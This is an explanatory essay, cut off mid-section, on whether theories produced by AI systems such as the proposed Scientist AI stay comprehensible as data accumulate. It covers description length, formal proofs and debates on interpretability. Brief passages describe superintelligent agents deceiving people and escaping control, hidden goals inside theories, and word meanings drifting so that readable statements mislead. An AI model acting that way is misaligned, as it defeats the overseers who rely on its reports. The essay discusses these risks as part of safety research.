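# Will scientific theories produced by AI stay comprehensible as they grow more complex?

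## What would it take for a machine-made theory to be comprehensible?

A scientific theory is a set of statements, in words, formulas or code, from which predictions or conclusions follow. Until recently, people wrote nearly all theories, so at least one person, the author, could usually explain each one. AI systems now also produce candidate laws of nature, predictive models and mathematical proofs. Some researchers hope to use this ability to build safer AI. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would write out explicit theories of the world that people could inspect.

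Inspecting a machine-made theory helps only if people can comprehend it. A theory is comprehensible here if a person can say why it gives the answers it does and can work out its answers in new cases. Machine-made theories may stay short and readable even as they cover more of the world, just as a few laws of mechanics cover falling stones, tides and moons. Or they may grow to millions of lines because each gain in accuracy requires more clauses and exceptions, and then nobody could take in the whole theory, even though each line is readable.

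### Explicit theories and networks that only predict

Most current AI systems make predictions without writing theories. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match the data. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) call such a system an oracle because it turns inputs into accurate predictions without explaining how the two are related. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids with superhuman accuracy but contributes no theory of protein folding. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) observes that anybody can now train a network that beats chess grandmasters, yet no one can look at the network's numbers and say what insight into chess it uses.

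A network might still contain a theory that it never writes down. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planetary orbits. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. On new solar systems, its predicted positions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and ran a symbolic regression (an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers) on its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance.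 The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the failure.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the earlier experiment had divided space into thousands of separate bins, and changed the training. When they used continuous coordinates, added some noise and gave the network a record of the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of an ellipse almost perfectly. When they gave it only the last two positions, it encoded the gravitational force instead, with an R² of about 0.999. So a network can encode something close to Newton's law. But the network with the longer record made better long-range predictions, and a developer who selected for accuracy alone would have discarded the one that encoded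 the force. The network also outputs positions rather than an equation, and Liu and colleagues concede that they found the force only because they knew what to look for.

### Predicting, checking, surveying and understanding

Suppose an astronomer can predict where any planet will be in the sky on any night by looking it up in a table. The closest historical example is Tycho Brahe, who recorded planetary positions with unmatched precision in the late sixteenth century. Philosophers disagree a little about how much he could predict. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that he could make reliable short-term predictions by interpolating between his entries. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, hold that he could not predict the planets' movements because he had not found the pattern. On either view, such a table is no help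 with a newly discovered planet.

An astronomer checks a table of planetary positions by pointing a telescope at a listed place and seeing whether the planet is there. She can check any one entry without looking at the others or knowing how anyone arrived at the numbers, and a camera with a suitable program could do it for her. In a mathematical theory, checking means establishing that each step is valid.

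To survey a table of daily planetary positions, a reader would have to read every line. For one planet over one year, that would take an evening. For eight planets over a thousand years, the table would have close to three million lines, and hardly anyone would finish it. A reader who did would know every position but still have no idea why Mars moves as it does. When a theory is an argument, surveying it means following every step.

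Understanding began with Johannes Kepler, who replaced the table with three laws. The planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus; the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times; and the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its mean distance. A person can use these laws on a new case in her head: a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes eight years to go round, since 4³ and 8² are both 64. But Kepler had to accept the ellipse as a bare fact. Isaac Newton derived it from the law of gravitation, and the derivation is short enough to sketch. Let r be the planet's distance from the Sun, θ its angle, u = 1/r, and h twice the area swept out per unit of time. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation then give

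d²u/dθ² + u = GM/h²

where M is the Sun's mass and G the gravitational constant. The right-hand side is a constant. It is a constant because the force varies as u² and the change of variables divides it by u², so that the two cancel. The solution is u = (GM/h²)(1 + e cos θ), with the angle measured from the planet's closest approach, and for any e from 0 up to (but not including) 1 this is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. With most other laws of force nothing cancels and the orbit does not close.

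Someone who has followed this can say why the orbits are ellipses and can answer questions that no table of positions covers. If the Sun had four times its mass, a planet on an orbit of the same size would complete it in half the time. If the eccentricity e is 1 or more, the body passes the Sun once and never returns, as some comets do. Understanding comes in degrees. Newton could not say why gravity follows an inverse-square law, and Freeborn credits Carl Friedrich Gauss with the next step in the explanation, which is that a field spreading evenly from a point in three-dimensional space thins out over spheres, whose area grows with the square of the distance.

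### What understanding adds to a correct prediction

One reason to want more than correct predictions is that a model can be right for different reasons. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that it may have captured a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of its training data. Within the range of past data, the three can look exactly alike.

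The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed a practical test, which Kaiser and colleagues adopt. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Newton's theory of gravity passes because anyone who grasps it can see at once that a planet must speed up as it falls towards the Sun.

Queloz and Beckmann explain why people value this ability. A track record covers only a few of the possible situations, most of them routine, and two people with identical records may respond differently to the first unfamiliar case. Asking for the principle, or posing a "what if" question, is quicker and more reliable. They add that the pattern of a person's errors is a less obvious sign of whether that person has a real model, because the errors of someone who has one occur where its assumptions fail rather than erratically. Newton's theory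 errs in this orderly way, missing a small part of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, close to the Sun, where gravity is strongest.

Other philosophers, among them Philipp Koralus, reply that competence is the only part of understanding worth caring about. Queloz and Beckmann answer that competence across all situations is too hard to observe directly, so people need a stand-in for it. This argument is persuasive for doctors and pilots but weaker for a machine-made theory, for two reasons. First, where tests are easy to run, a million of them may be better evidence of competence than an interview. Second, the signs of understanding are reliable because people find it hard to explain well what they have not grasped, and an AI system trained to produce fluent explanations may not have that difficulty.

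Another argument, which does not depend on reliability, is that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand (*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, 2026). The astronomer with the table, for example, can strike out an entry that does not match the sky, but she cannot tell which other entries share the fault.

Kaiser and colleagues also try to quantify intelligibility. They divide the number of constants that scientists had to measure or fit by the number of meaningful variables, then subtract the result from 1. Newton's law of gravitation has four variables (the force, two masses and a distance) and one constant, G, so it scores 3/4. AlphaFold 2 scores about −2,000. The ranking is sensible, but the measure is crude because it counts a whole array of fitted weights as one constant and, by design, leaves out how difficult the mathematics is.

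### Description length, prior and posterior

We measure a theory's size separately, by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. For a theory M and data D, the usual quantity of interest is L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the length of the theory and L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to record whatever the theory leaves unpredicted in the data. Brahe's records of planetary positions grow by a line with every observation, while Kepler's laws stay the same length and each planet adds only a few numbers, such as the size and elongation of its ellipse, plus the small remaining errors.

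A theory's prior is the probability a reasoner assigns it before seeing the data. Under a simplicity prior, this probability halves with every additional bit of description length, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability. The posterior is the probability after seeing the data, and it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under the theory. The two theories end up equally probable if the data are about a thousand times more probable under the longer one.

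Queloz and Beckmann distinguish elegant understanding from opaque understanding. Both predict accurately, but elegant understanding uses a short model, such as Newton's, while opaque understanding uses a vast and inscrutable one. They count many neural networks as opaque, along with large climate models. People wrote those climate models as program code that anyone with the training can read line by line, so even an explicit theory can be opaque. On their account, human theories stay compact largely because scientists have to demonstrate and teach them, and a system trained only for accuracy is under no such pressure. A simplicity prior would add a different pressure, favouring theories that take fewer bits to state, whether or not anyone has to teach them.

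### Formal proofs

In mathematics, checking has become fully mechanical. David Hilbert defined a proof, about a century ago, as a sequence of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Here is one with three lines, the first two of which serve as assumptions:

1. If the Sun's pull falls off with the square of the distance, the planets move in ellipses.
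2. The Sun's pull falls off with the square of the distance.
3. The planets move in ellipses.

To check it, a program only needs to confirm that line 1 has the form "if P, then Q", that line 2 is P and that line 3 is Q. The program doesn't have to know what a planet is, and it doesn't check the interesting part, which is the cancellation that makes line 1 true.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, is software that checks every step of a proof that a person or AI system has written as code. A university lecture, *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, shows how the three lines above become a Lean function that takes proofs of "P implies Q" and of P and returns a proof of Q. A small program called the kernel does the checking, and users have to trust it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that they need not trust the much larger machinery that helps to find proofs, because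 the kernel rejects any invalid proof the machinery produces.

The formal statement is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language, and the kernel does not check that it means what its author intended. If someone had defined "ellipse" in a way that also included spirals, the proof would still pass, but the theorem would mean something else. The kernel also accepts a theorem that assumes more than its author intended, according to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026). *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that used Lean, judged that only human review can catch such mistakes. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that people write the formal statement in a separate, trusted file and use a tool to compare it with what the proof has established.

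Much of the evidence on comprehensibility comes from proofs, the best-documented case of machine results that people can check but do not understand. With a theory about nature, it is hard to separate doubts about whether people understand it from doubts about whether it is true, since new data may always overturn it. Once a proof checker has accepted a proof of the right statement, there is little doubt left that the result is true. Mathematicians have also argued in print about comprehensibility for some fifty years, beginning with computer proofs too long to survey, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko counted surveyability among his criteria for a proof. Some projects now do without a human reader by design. In the hardware project that *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes, no person reviews the proofs themselves; the reviewer asks only whether each proof passed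 the checker and whether its statement is the intended one. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) welcomes the time this saves, which people can spend judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful, though somebody still has to be able to follow a proof to judge whether it is insightful.

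## Why do the designers of Scientist AI expect readable theories?

Leading AI companies are building agents, systems that act in the world to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such systems could deceive people and escape their control, and proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative. Scientist AI would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. Its designers consider it a core safety requirement that people understand why the system gives its answers.

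### A world model and an inference machine

The world model generates theories that explain the data. Each theory is a causal model, which consists of a set of statements about the world and a record of which ones describe direct causes of which others. The statements may be in ordinary or formal language. Several theories usually fit the same data, so the world model keeps them all and assigns each a posterior probability.

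The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass to show why this needs a separate component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that according to a theory, it rains on 20% of mornings, rain always wets the grass, and a sprinkler wets it on 10% of dry mornings. Reasoning from rain to wet grass is easy, but reasoning from wet grass back to rain requires adding up every way the grass could have become wet. Rain contributes 0.2 and the sprinkler contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of rain is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. With thirty possible causes, each present or absent, there are over a billion combinations to consider, and each further cause doubles the number. The network learns to estimate the result without doing the whole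 sum.

The designers propose building the world model with generative flow networks, which would learn to generate theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The inference machine can then train on examples simulated from those theories, so the amount of real data does not limit its training.

### Do short theories look like human science?

The case for readability starts from the simplicity prior, which favours the shorter of two theories that predict the data equally well. But the prior only ranks theories, and the shortest may still be very long. Bengio and colleagues argue that a description of how the world works is small, noting that Wikipedia contains little text compared with the data used to train language models. A theory the size of Wikipedia would be compact by that standard, yet nobody could read it in a lifetime. Length also depends on the language in which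 the theory is written. Kepler's first law is short in a language that has a word for "ellipse", and a language designed for a machine might have short words for concepts that no person has. The designers call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

They next argue that compact theories will tend to be sparse causal models, in which each statement depends directly on only a few others. Arithmetic supports part of this. For twenty statements that can each be true or false, a table with a probability for every combination has about a million entries. If each statement depends on at most two others, four probabilities per statement are enough, so the theory needs at most eighty numbers and a list of the connections. Sparse theories are therefore short, provided that the world really has so few direct connections.

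A short theory need not be sparse. Newton's law of gravity takes one line, but in his theory every body pulls on every other, so the causal model connects them all. A sparse theory can also be too large to follow as a whole. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to favour "a large number of simpler and specialized causal mechanisms". A person could read any one of these mechanisms, but nobody could follow a theory made up of a million of them.

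The designers appeal to the history of science to show that readable theories can also predict well. Scientists write their theories in language that people understand, and those theories explain a great deal of data. This is good evidence that readability and accuracy can go together, but weaker evidence about what a machine would produce, because human theories, as the designers acknowledge, are interpretable by construction. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the need to teach theories keeps human ones compact. Scientist AI would not have to teach its theories to anyone, and the designers assume that they would resemble those of human science anyway.

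### Go, physics and the work left to the network

A theory can be readable even when the network is very complicated, if the difficult computation happens in the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. Its nine rules fit on one page of code, and that page is the whole world model. No computer can play Go perfectly, and even strong play takes a large neural network such as AlphaGo, which became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. They also use physics as an example. Its basic equations take very few bits to state, but predicting a molecule's properties from them requires computationally intensive simulations or large networks. They say that this pattern "seems generally true and probably has an explanation", but they don't give one.

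Go is a favourable example because people made its rules short enough for players to learn. AlphaGo's programmers also gave it the rules, whereas Scientist AI would have to discover its theories. Its designers observe that systems with an explicit world model dominate in games and simulations, where the model is known in advance, but have generally been less successful where they had to learn it. The designers suspect that earlier world models were not rich enough and that inference methods were too weak.

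Physics is better evidence, because nobody designed the laws of nature to be readable. But it is also the science where the shortest laws cover the most cases. A theory of a living cell would have to describe thousands of proteins and what each one does, and the equations of physics give people no usable way to shorten that list.

Even where the division works, people may read the theory and still be unable to explain the answer. Someone who knows the rules of Go can survey all of them and tell whether a move is legal, but cannot say why AlphaGo's move is good or find the best move in a new position. By the definition used here, the theory would be surveyable but not fully comprehensible.

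Bengio and colleagues accept that the network's direct answer will often be more precise than a causal explanation and "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the network to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition where a stream will go, and may be unable to put that judgement into words. As a remedy, they propose letting users ask the system for more and more detailed explanations.

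### Network parameters as a last resort

In some fields, people have found no good theory and have instead fit a neural network to the data. Bengio and colleagues believe the world model could still improve on this by splitting the problem into small causal mechanisms, some of which might contain a complicated numerical formula. In principle, a theory could even include all the parameters of a network. They call this a last resort because such a theory would be very long. A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to write down, so its prior probability is tiny compared with that of a theory that fits on a page.

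The penalty guarantees a readable result only if a compact theory explains the data equally well and the generator finds it. The designers do not show that such a theory exists in every field, and they acknowledge that finding one is hard. They compare the search to that of a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. That person could miss a mountain unless they visited every spot. The designers suggest giving the system all existing human theories as candidates, which would help least in fields where people have none.

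Researchers had tested little of this by February 2025. They had used these methods to generate causal models, but only for theories confined to one domain and short enough for a network much smaller than those of the leading AI systems to handle. These experiments show that a network can generate explicit theories, but not whether the theories would stay readable if they covered much more of the world.

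### From whole theories to single statements

The original proposal allowed theories in ordinary language, and later versions made it central. In a talk that November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a neural network that estimates the probability that one statement is true, given other statements and the training data. Many of the statements are about latent variables, which are things nobody observes directly, such as a hidden cause or a person's intention. A sentence names each variable and is supposed to fix its meaning, which in older probabilistic models came from labelled examples.

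The new design also separates facts from claims. A proven theorem enters the training data as "X is true", whereas a social media post enters as "someone wrote X". The network must then evaluate the truth of X as one possible explanation for the post. Users can ask directly whether X is true, rather than only what a person would probably say about it.

When an audience member asked what might prove hard, Bengio said that the meaning of a latent variable might drift away from the words that name it. He has arguments that this should not happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested checking whether the system uses words the same way an ordinary language model does. Such drift would undermine readability and be hard to notice. A person could read the sentence "this drug is safe" without difficulty and be misled, because the network had come to use it to mean something else.

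In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that training aims to produce a predictor that "fits the data and has a small description length". He still preferred brevity, but now in the predictor rather than in a written theory. He also said that the approach could reuse most of the tools behind today's leading systems, and that he was working on an agent built from the same predictor.

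### Does the system still write a theory?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest account of the later design, which has two main components, a Predictor and an Explainer. The Predictor can estimate the probability of an answer directly. Alternatively, the Explainer proposes a small set of relevant statements, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is and how probable the answer would be if that statement were true or false. The system averages the results over several such sets and can return the statements with its answer. For a mathematical conjecture, the statements might form a sketch of a proof.

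The mathematics still includes whole theories. The Predictor should approximate a posterior over causal models, each of which supplies an equation for every statement anyone could make about the world, and the suggested prior still favours short models. Bengio and colleagues say that a causal model cannot be an explicit list of equations, because there are endlessly many such statements, so they treat it as a computer program that produces the equation for any given statement. The program itself could be short. But the trained system outputs probabilities and small sets of statements, and nothing in the described pipeline requires it to write out one of these programs in full.

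The original argument for readability therefore no longer applies in the same way. In the 2025 design, the prior was supposed to shorten the theories that the world model wrote and people read. In the later design, the prior helps define the ideal probabilities, and people read statements that the Explainer has selected for one question. These explanations can be short even if the underlying causal model is large. They help a person understand one answer, but their brevity isn't evidence that the whole theory is short, and they don't give people a complete theory to read.

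An explanation of this kind must also account for the system's answer. *Latent Coherence* (October 2026) expresses this requirement as the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X|z), where X is the answer and z runs over the possible explanations. In the grass example, the probability of wet grass should be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the Predictor directly estimated 0.5, the explanation in terms of rain and sprinklers would not account for that answer. The training objective for Scientist AI penalises such mismatches. Current language models get no such training, and earlier research found that they break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one.

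An explanation can make the two numbers agree and still be a bad one. A coin toss in another city passes the test, since 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.28 is also 0.28, but it explains nothing about the grass. Bengio and colleagues rely on training to favour statements that improve the predictions. They also expect words to keep their ordinary meanings, because a statement with a hidden meaning would take extra bits to describe and would fit less of the data. They treat this as an assumption that developers must test, for example by checking whether the system gives a sentence and its translation the same probability. They concede that the network may contain information that could affect its answers even though no statement expresses it.

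## Does a preference for simple theories keep them short as data accumulate?

A simplicity prior makes long theories improbable initially, but it sets no maximum length. Bengio and colleagues leave the length of Scientist AI's theories unlimited so that the range of candidates is wide enough to include good ones. The length of the most probable theories then depends on how much data the system has.

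### A fixed cost and a growing gain

Suppose theory A takes 100 bits to write down and theory B takes 160. Before any data come in, B is 2⁶⁰ times less probable than A, or about a billion billion times. But B predicts better, by half a bit per observation on average, which means that it typically gives each observation a probability about 1.4 times as high as A does. After n observations, the expected log-odds for B (the base-2 logarithm of B's probability divided by A's) are

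0.5n − 60

B's extra length lowers its log-odds relative to A by 60 bits once, while its better fit raises them by half a bit with every observation. The two theories are therefore equally probable after 120 observations. After 200, the log-odds are 40 bits in B's favor, so B is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as probable as A.

A prior that penalizes length more heavily only delays this. If every bit of length counted double, B would start 120 bits behind and overtake A after 240 observations. Even if a theory is a million bits longer than its rival and gains only a thousandth of a bit on it per observation, it overtakes the rival after a billion observations.

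Choosing a different language for the theories doesn't keep them short either. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains the theorem that the shortest programs for printing the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, however much data there are. A better language can therefore save at most a fixed number of bits, and it cannot stop a description from growing.

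Extra bits lower a theory's prior probability, and only better predictions can make up for that. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that Scientist AI's theories are unlikely to contain hidden goals, because instructions for a hidden agent would lengthen a theory without improving its predictions. But ten bits that describe a real regularity, and improve the predictions by half a bit per observation, make up for their penalty after twenty observations. So the prior is good at excluding padding, but useful detail still accumulates, and nobody could cut it without making the predictions worse.

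### The price of one more parameter

Under the minimum description length principle, the best theory is the one with the smallest total L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the theory plus the length of whatever it leaves unpredicted. Grünwald illustrates this with a curve drawn through points on a graph. A straight line is short but misses the pattern. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can always be made to pass through all n points, but it also reproduces the noise and predicts new points badly. A curve in between, with a few coefficients and small errors, usually has the smallest total. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the same trade-off applies to any parameter, since one that takes more bits to describe must shorten the record of the data by correspondingly more.

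The number of bits needed to state a parameter also depends on the data. Writing a number to thirty decimal places is pointless if the observations fix only the first two. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry*, a paper on choosing models for polarised light, gives the standard result, due to the statistician Jorma Rissanen. With n observations, the uncertainty of an estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the useful precision is about ½ log₂ n bits. This number rises very slowly, while the total number of bits saved by a useful parameter rises in proportion to n. A parameter is worth including once it saves more than (log₂ n)/(2n) bits per observation, and that threshold falls steeply as n grows.

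The table below applies this to an invented world with infinitely many details. The most useful detail saves 1 bit per observation, the second saves a quarter of a bit, the third a ninth, and so on, and each takes one parameter to describe.

| Observations | Cost of one parameter | Smallest saving per observation that covers the cost | Details worth including |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 5 bits | 0.005 bits | 14 |
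| 1 million | 10 bits | 0.00001 bits | about 320 |
| 1 billion | 15 bits | 0.000000015 bits | about 8,200 |

The theory grows far more slowly than the data. A million times as many observations justify roughly 600 times as many details. But the theory never stops growing, so one that a person could learn in an afternoon eventually becomes a large reference work.

### Worlds where the theory stops growing

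If the invented world had only five details, a system would soon include all five, and further data would only add digits to five numbers. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) gives a mathematical account of the difference. It defines predictive information as the number of bits that past observations provide about future ones. A theory that captures all of this information must be at least that many bits long.

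They simulated three chains of a billion spins, which are tiny magnets that point up or down. In the first chain, each spin influenced only its neighbours, always with the same strength. An observer needed only the last spin to predict the next, so the predictive information soon levelled off. In the second chain, the strength of the influence changed every 400,000 spins. An observer had to learn this one number and could estimate it more precisely from a longer stretch, so the predictive information grew with the logarithm of the stretch's length. In the third chain, spins also influenced distant spins, more weakly the further away they were. Longer stretches revealed ever fainter influences, so the predictive information grew much faster, as a power of the length.

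When the length of a theory with K parameters grows logarithmically, it grows as (K/2) log₂ N, where N is the number of observations, which is Rissanen's half a logarithm per parameter. The number of parameters stays fixed and only their precision increases, whereas under power-law growth the theory keeps gaining parameters.

English text seems to belong with the third chain. The mathematician Claude Shannon asked readers to guess the next letter of a passage, and according to *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, his results show power-law growth, as do later analyses of large collections of text. This is only indirect evidence about a theory of English, since part of what a reader learns from a long passage is its topic. Bialek and colleagues think the stream of data reaching the human senses probably also keeps yielding new predictive information. If so, they write, the space needed to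 describe it "grows and grows" the longer people observe the world.

A finite theory may be no easier for people to read than an infinite one. Bialek and colleagues consider a patch of brain tissue devoted to recognising objects, with about five billion connections between its cells. Someone who moves their eyes three times a second for ten years gets at most about a billion looks at the world. Because the learner has more adjustable connections than examples, it never comes near the point where more data only improves precision, and they suggest treating such a model as if it had unlimited parameters. For human readers, whether the complete theory is short enough to read matters more than whether it is finite.

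### Physics, cells, patients and economies

Fundamental physics is the best candidate for a short, finished theory. The Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity, has about 25 constants that physicists must measure. At 15 bits each, they take less than 400 bits to write down. Since the 1970s, experiments have mostly added digits to these constants. The main exception is the discovery that neutrinos have mass, which added several constants to the list.

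Cell biology looks more like a case of endless detail. In 2012, researchers at Stanford University and the J. Craig Venter Institute published the first computer model of a whole cell, that of *Mycoplasma genitalium*. This bacterium has only 525 genes, but the model links 28 submodels and uses more than 1,900 measured parameters gathered from over 900 publications. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and use different ones in different tissues. Better data have so far mostly added detail, though biologists may yet find principles that reduce it.

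The body and the economy are probably just as detailed, but researchers have had less data with which to justify long theories. In a trial with 1,000 patients, a parameter has to save at least 0.005 bits per patient, so a theory based on that trial alone will be short however complicated the body is. With the records of a hundred million patients, the threshold is tens of thousands of times lower. In economics, seventy years of quarterly figures make only 280 observations, and the economy changes during that time, as the interactions did in the second spin chain, so a detail may go out of date before there is enough data to justify including it. The short theories in these fields are therefore weak evidence about what a machine would write if it had far more data.

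### Why limited computing power multiplies theories

With unlimited computing power, a system that judged theories only by description length would have little reason to keep a separate theory of chemistry. The rules of chemistry follow from quantum physics, so including them would lengthen the description without improving any prediction. But Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the properties of a large molecule directly from the quantum equations, and this affects which theories Scientist AI would prefer.

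At scale, Scientist AI would use a neural network, called the inference machine, to estimate how probable the data are under each theory. A theory whose predictions are hard to compute often gives high probability to only a few outcomes, and a network with limited resources may fail to find them. Suppose that quantum physics, worked out exactly, gives an observed chemical reaction a probability of 0.5, but the network's rough calculation gives only 0.05. An approximate chemical rule gives 0.3, which the network can calculate accurately. Because the network cannot accurately calculate what quantum physics predicts, the system will favor the chemical rule over the true theory by a factor of six. After ten similar observations, that factor grows to about sixty million.

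Bengio and colleagues expect this to happen repeatedly as the objects of study get larger. Quantum physics is preferable for small systems, chemistry for larger molecules and biology for even larger systems, although biological concepts predict only some of the more abstract properties. Each approximate theory is reliable only within its domain, so the AI has to choose a theory that suits the question.

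The pressure to limit computation partly helps readability. Theories that take a lot of computation are often very detailed, so this pressure favours simpler individual theories, but it also increases their number. If five hundred domains each have a theory of 1,000 bits, the collection takes half a million bits, plus a statement of where each theory applies. A doctor who wants to know why a drug disturbs the heartbeat may need one theory of how it binds to a protein, another of how the heart muscle responds, and some account of how the two connect. She may also be unable to learn why the binding theory holds, because deriving it from quantum physics would take too much computation.

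With more computing power, the network could apply the general theories more widely and would need fewer approximations. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how many would remain. Human scientists handle their own large collection of approximations by specializing, so no one has to read them all.

### Could a complete world model be readable?

Researchers disagree about whether explicit theories would still be readable in an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that the apparent readability of explicit models is largely an illusion. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand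 because of its labels, which have no effect on the calculation. With different labels, the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. If the labels were random strings, the calculation would still run, but a reader could not tell what it was about.

For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal symbols to things in the world. A developer who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check that it reliably represents trees, as she would for a part of a neural network that seems to respond to trees. He even sees neural networks' lack of labels as an advantage, because nobody is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled network.

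Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, agreed with the post's main point but objected in a comment that the post ignores size. A probabilistic program with five unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than a neural network that solves the same problem with five thousand, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. (Reading a trillion parameters at one per second would take about 32,000 years.) Byrnes expects an explicit model to need billions of unlabelled nodes and connections by the time it supports general intelligence. He thinks today's probabilistic programs, which have a handful of parameters that people can interpret, give a misleading impression of these larger models.

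More data about a detailed world justify a longer theory, as Byrnes expects, but his figure of billions is his own judgement and doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Teams can repair and extend some very large explicit models piece by piece, such as game engines and epidemic simulators, even though these are too complicated for any one person to understand completely. But people named the parts of those models as they wrote them. A machine that inferred its own parts from data would also have to name them, and Wentworth's question about whether the names fit would apply to each one.

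Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, is more optimistic. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he proposes building a world model in a symbolic language, separate from any agent, and argues that strong compression would itself make the model well organised. Suppose a system describes a thousand oak trees at 10,000 bits each, and 9,000 of those bits are the same for every oak. Describing each tree separately takes ten million bits. Describing the shared features once, and then only how each tree differs, takes about one million. Similar savings are possible at every level, from leaves to forests, so Ruthenis expects the shortest description of the world to be a hierarchy that states each shared fact once.

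As evidence that such a hierarchy exists, he points out that people already use one. Human working memory is tiny, yet people understand bodies in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells, and each step is simple once they understand the earlier ones. A machine might still invent an alien language, so he suggests that developers could measure length in a language people know, such as Python. The machine would then have to define any new language in Python first, as briefly as possible, and a reader could follow those definitions back to familiar terms. An opaque neural network would make a long definition, so it would be penalized, as it would be under Scientist AI's prior.

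Ruthenis compares reading the resulting model to understanding "a vast complex codebase" while also learning new physics from a textbook, so he and Byrnes can agree that the model would be enormous. They disagree about whether a person could pick any part of it and work out what it means.

The argument from human understanding is weaker than it looks, because people have naturally made the most progress with the parts of the world that divide into steps small enough for them. The shapes of proteins, which AlphaFold 2 predicts without a theory that people can use, may not be among those parts. A machine may also fail to find the shortest description of its data, since Grünwald notes that no program can do so for every possible set of data. A description that is good but not the shortest may contain repetition and lack the tidy hierarchy. A researcher in program induction, which studies how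 machines can infer programs from examples, told Ruthenis that his plan seemed to need a major revolution in that field, where people have proposed hierarchical representations for decades. Ruthenis replied that he intends to use other tools. On the funding site Manifund, the first possible cause of failure he lists is that no easily specified search recovers an interpretable model.

Byrnes raised a different objection. A system could find out an effectively unlimited amount about wrinkled shirts, he wrote, down to whether the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on what the sheep ate. He thinks only an agent that wants something can decide what is worth knowing. Ruthenis answered that developers can make that choice themselves by assembling data about the one phenomenon they want to understand. He added that a good model stores components and combines them when needed, as a person can imagine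 a triangular light bulb without having already stored the idea. Restricting the data would keep the theory smaller but would mean giving up a single theory that covers everything.

Even successful compression need not produce a written theory. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that describing a model first and then the data is generally not the most efficient way to compress. The prequential code instead predicts each observation from the earlier ones and records only what the prediction missed, so nobody has to write down the model's parameters. If developers reward a system only for compression, it may learn to predict very well without producing a readable theory. To get one, they would have to require it separately and accept some loss of efficiency.

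## Is a short theory one that people can understand?

People may not understand a theory even if developers require the system to write it out and it fits on a page. The theory's length depends on the language the system uses, and Scientist AI's design leaves that choice open.

### The same theory in two languages

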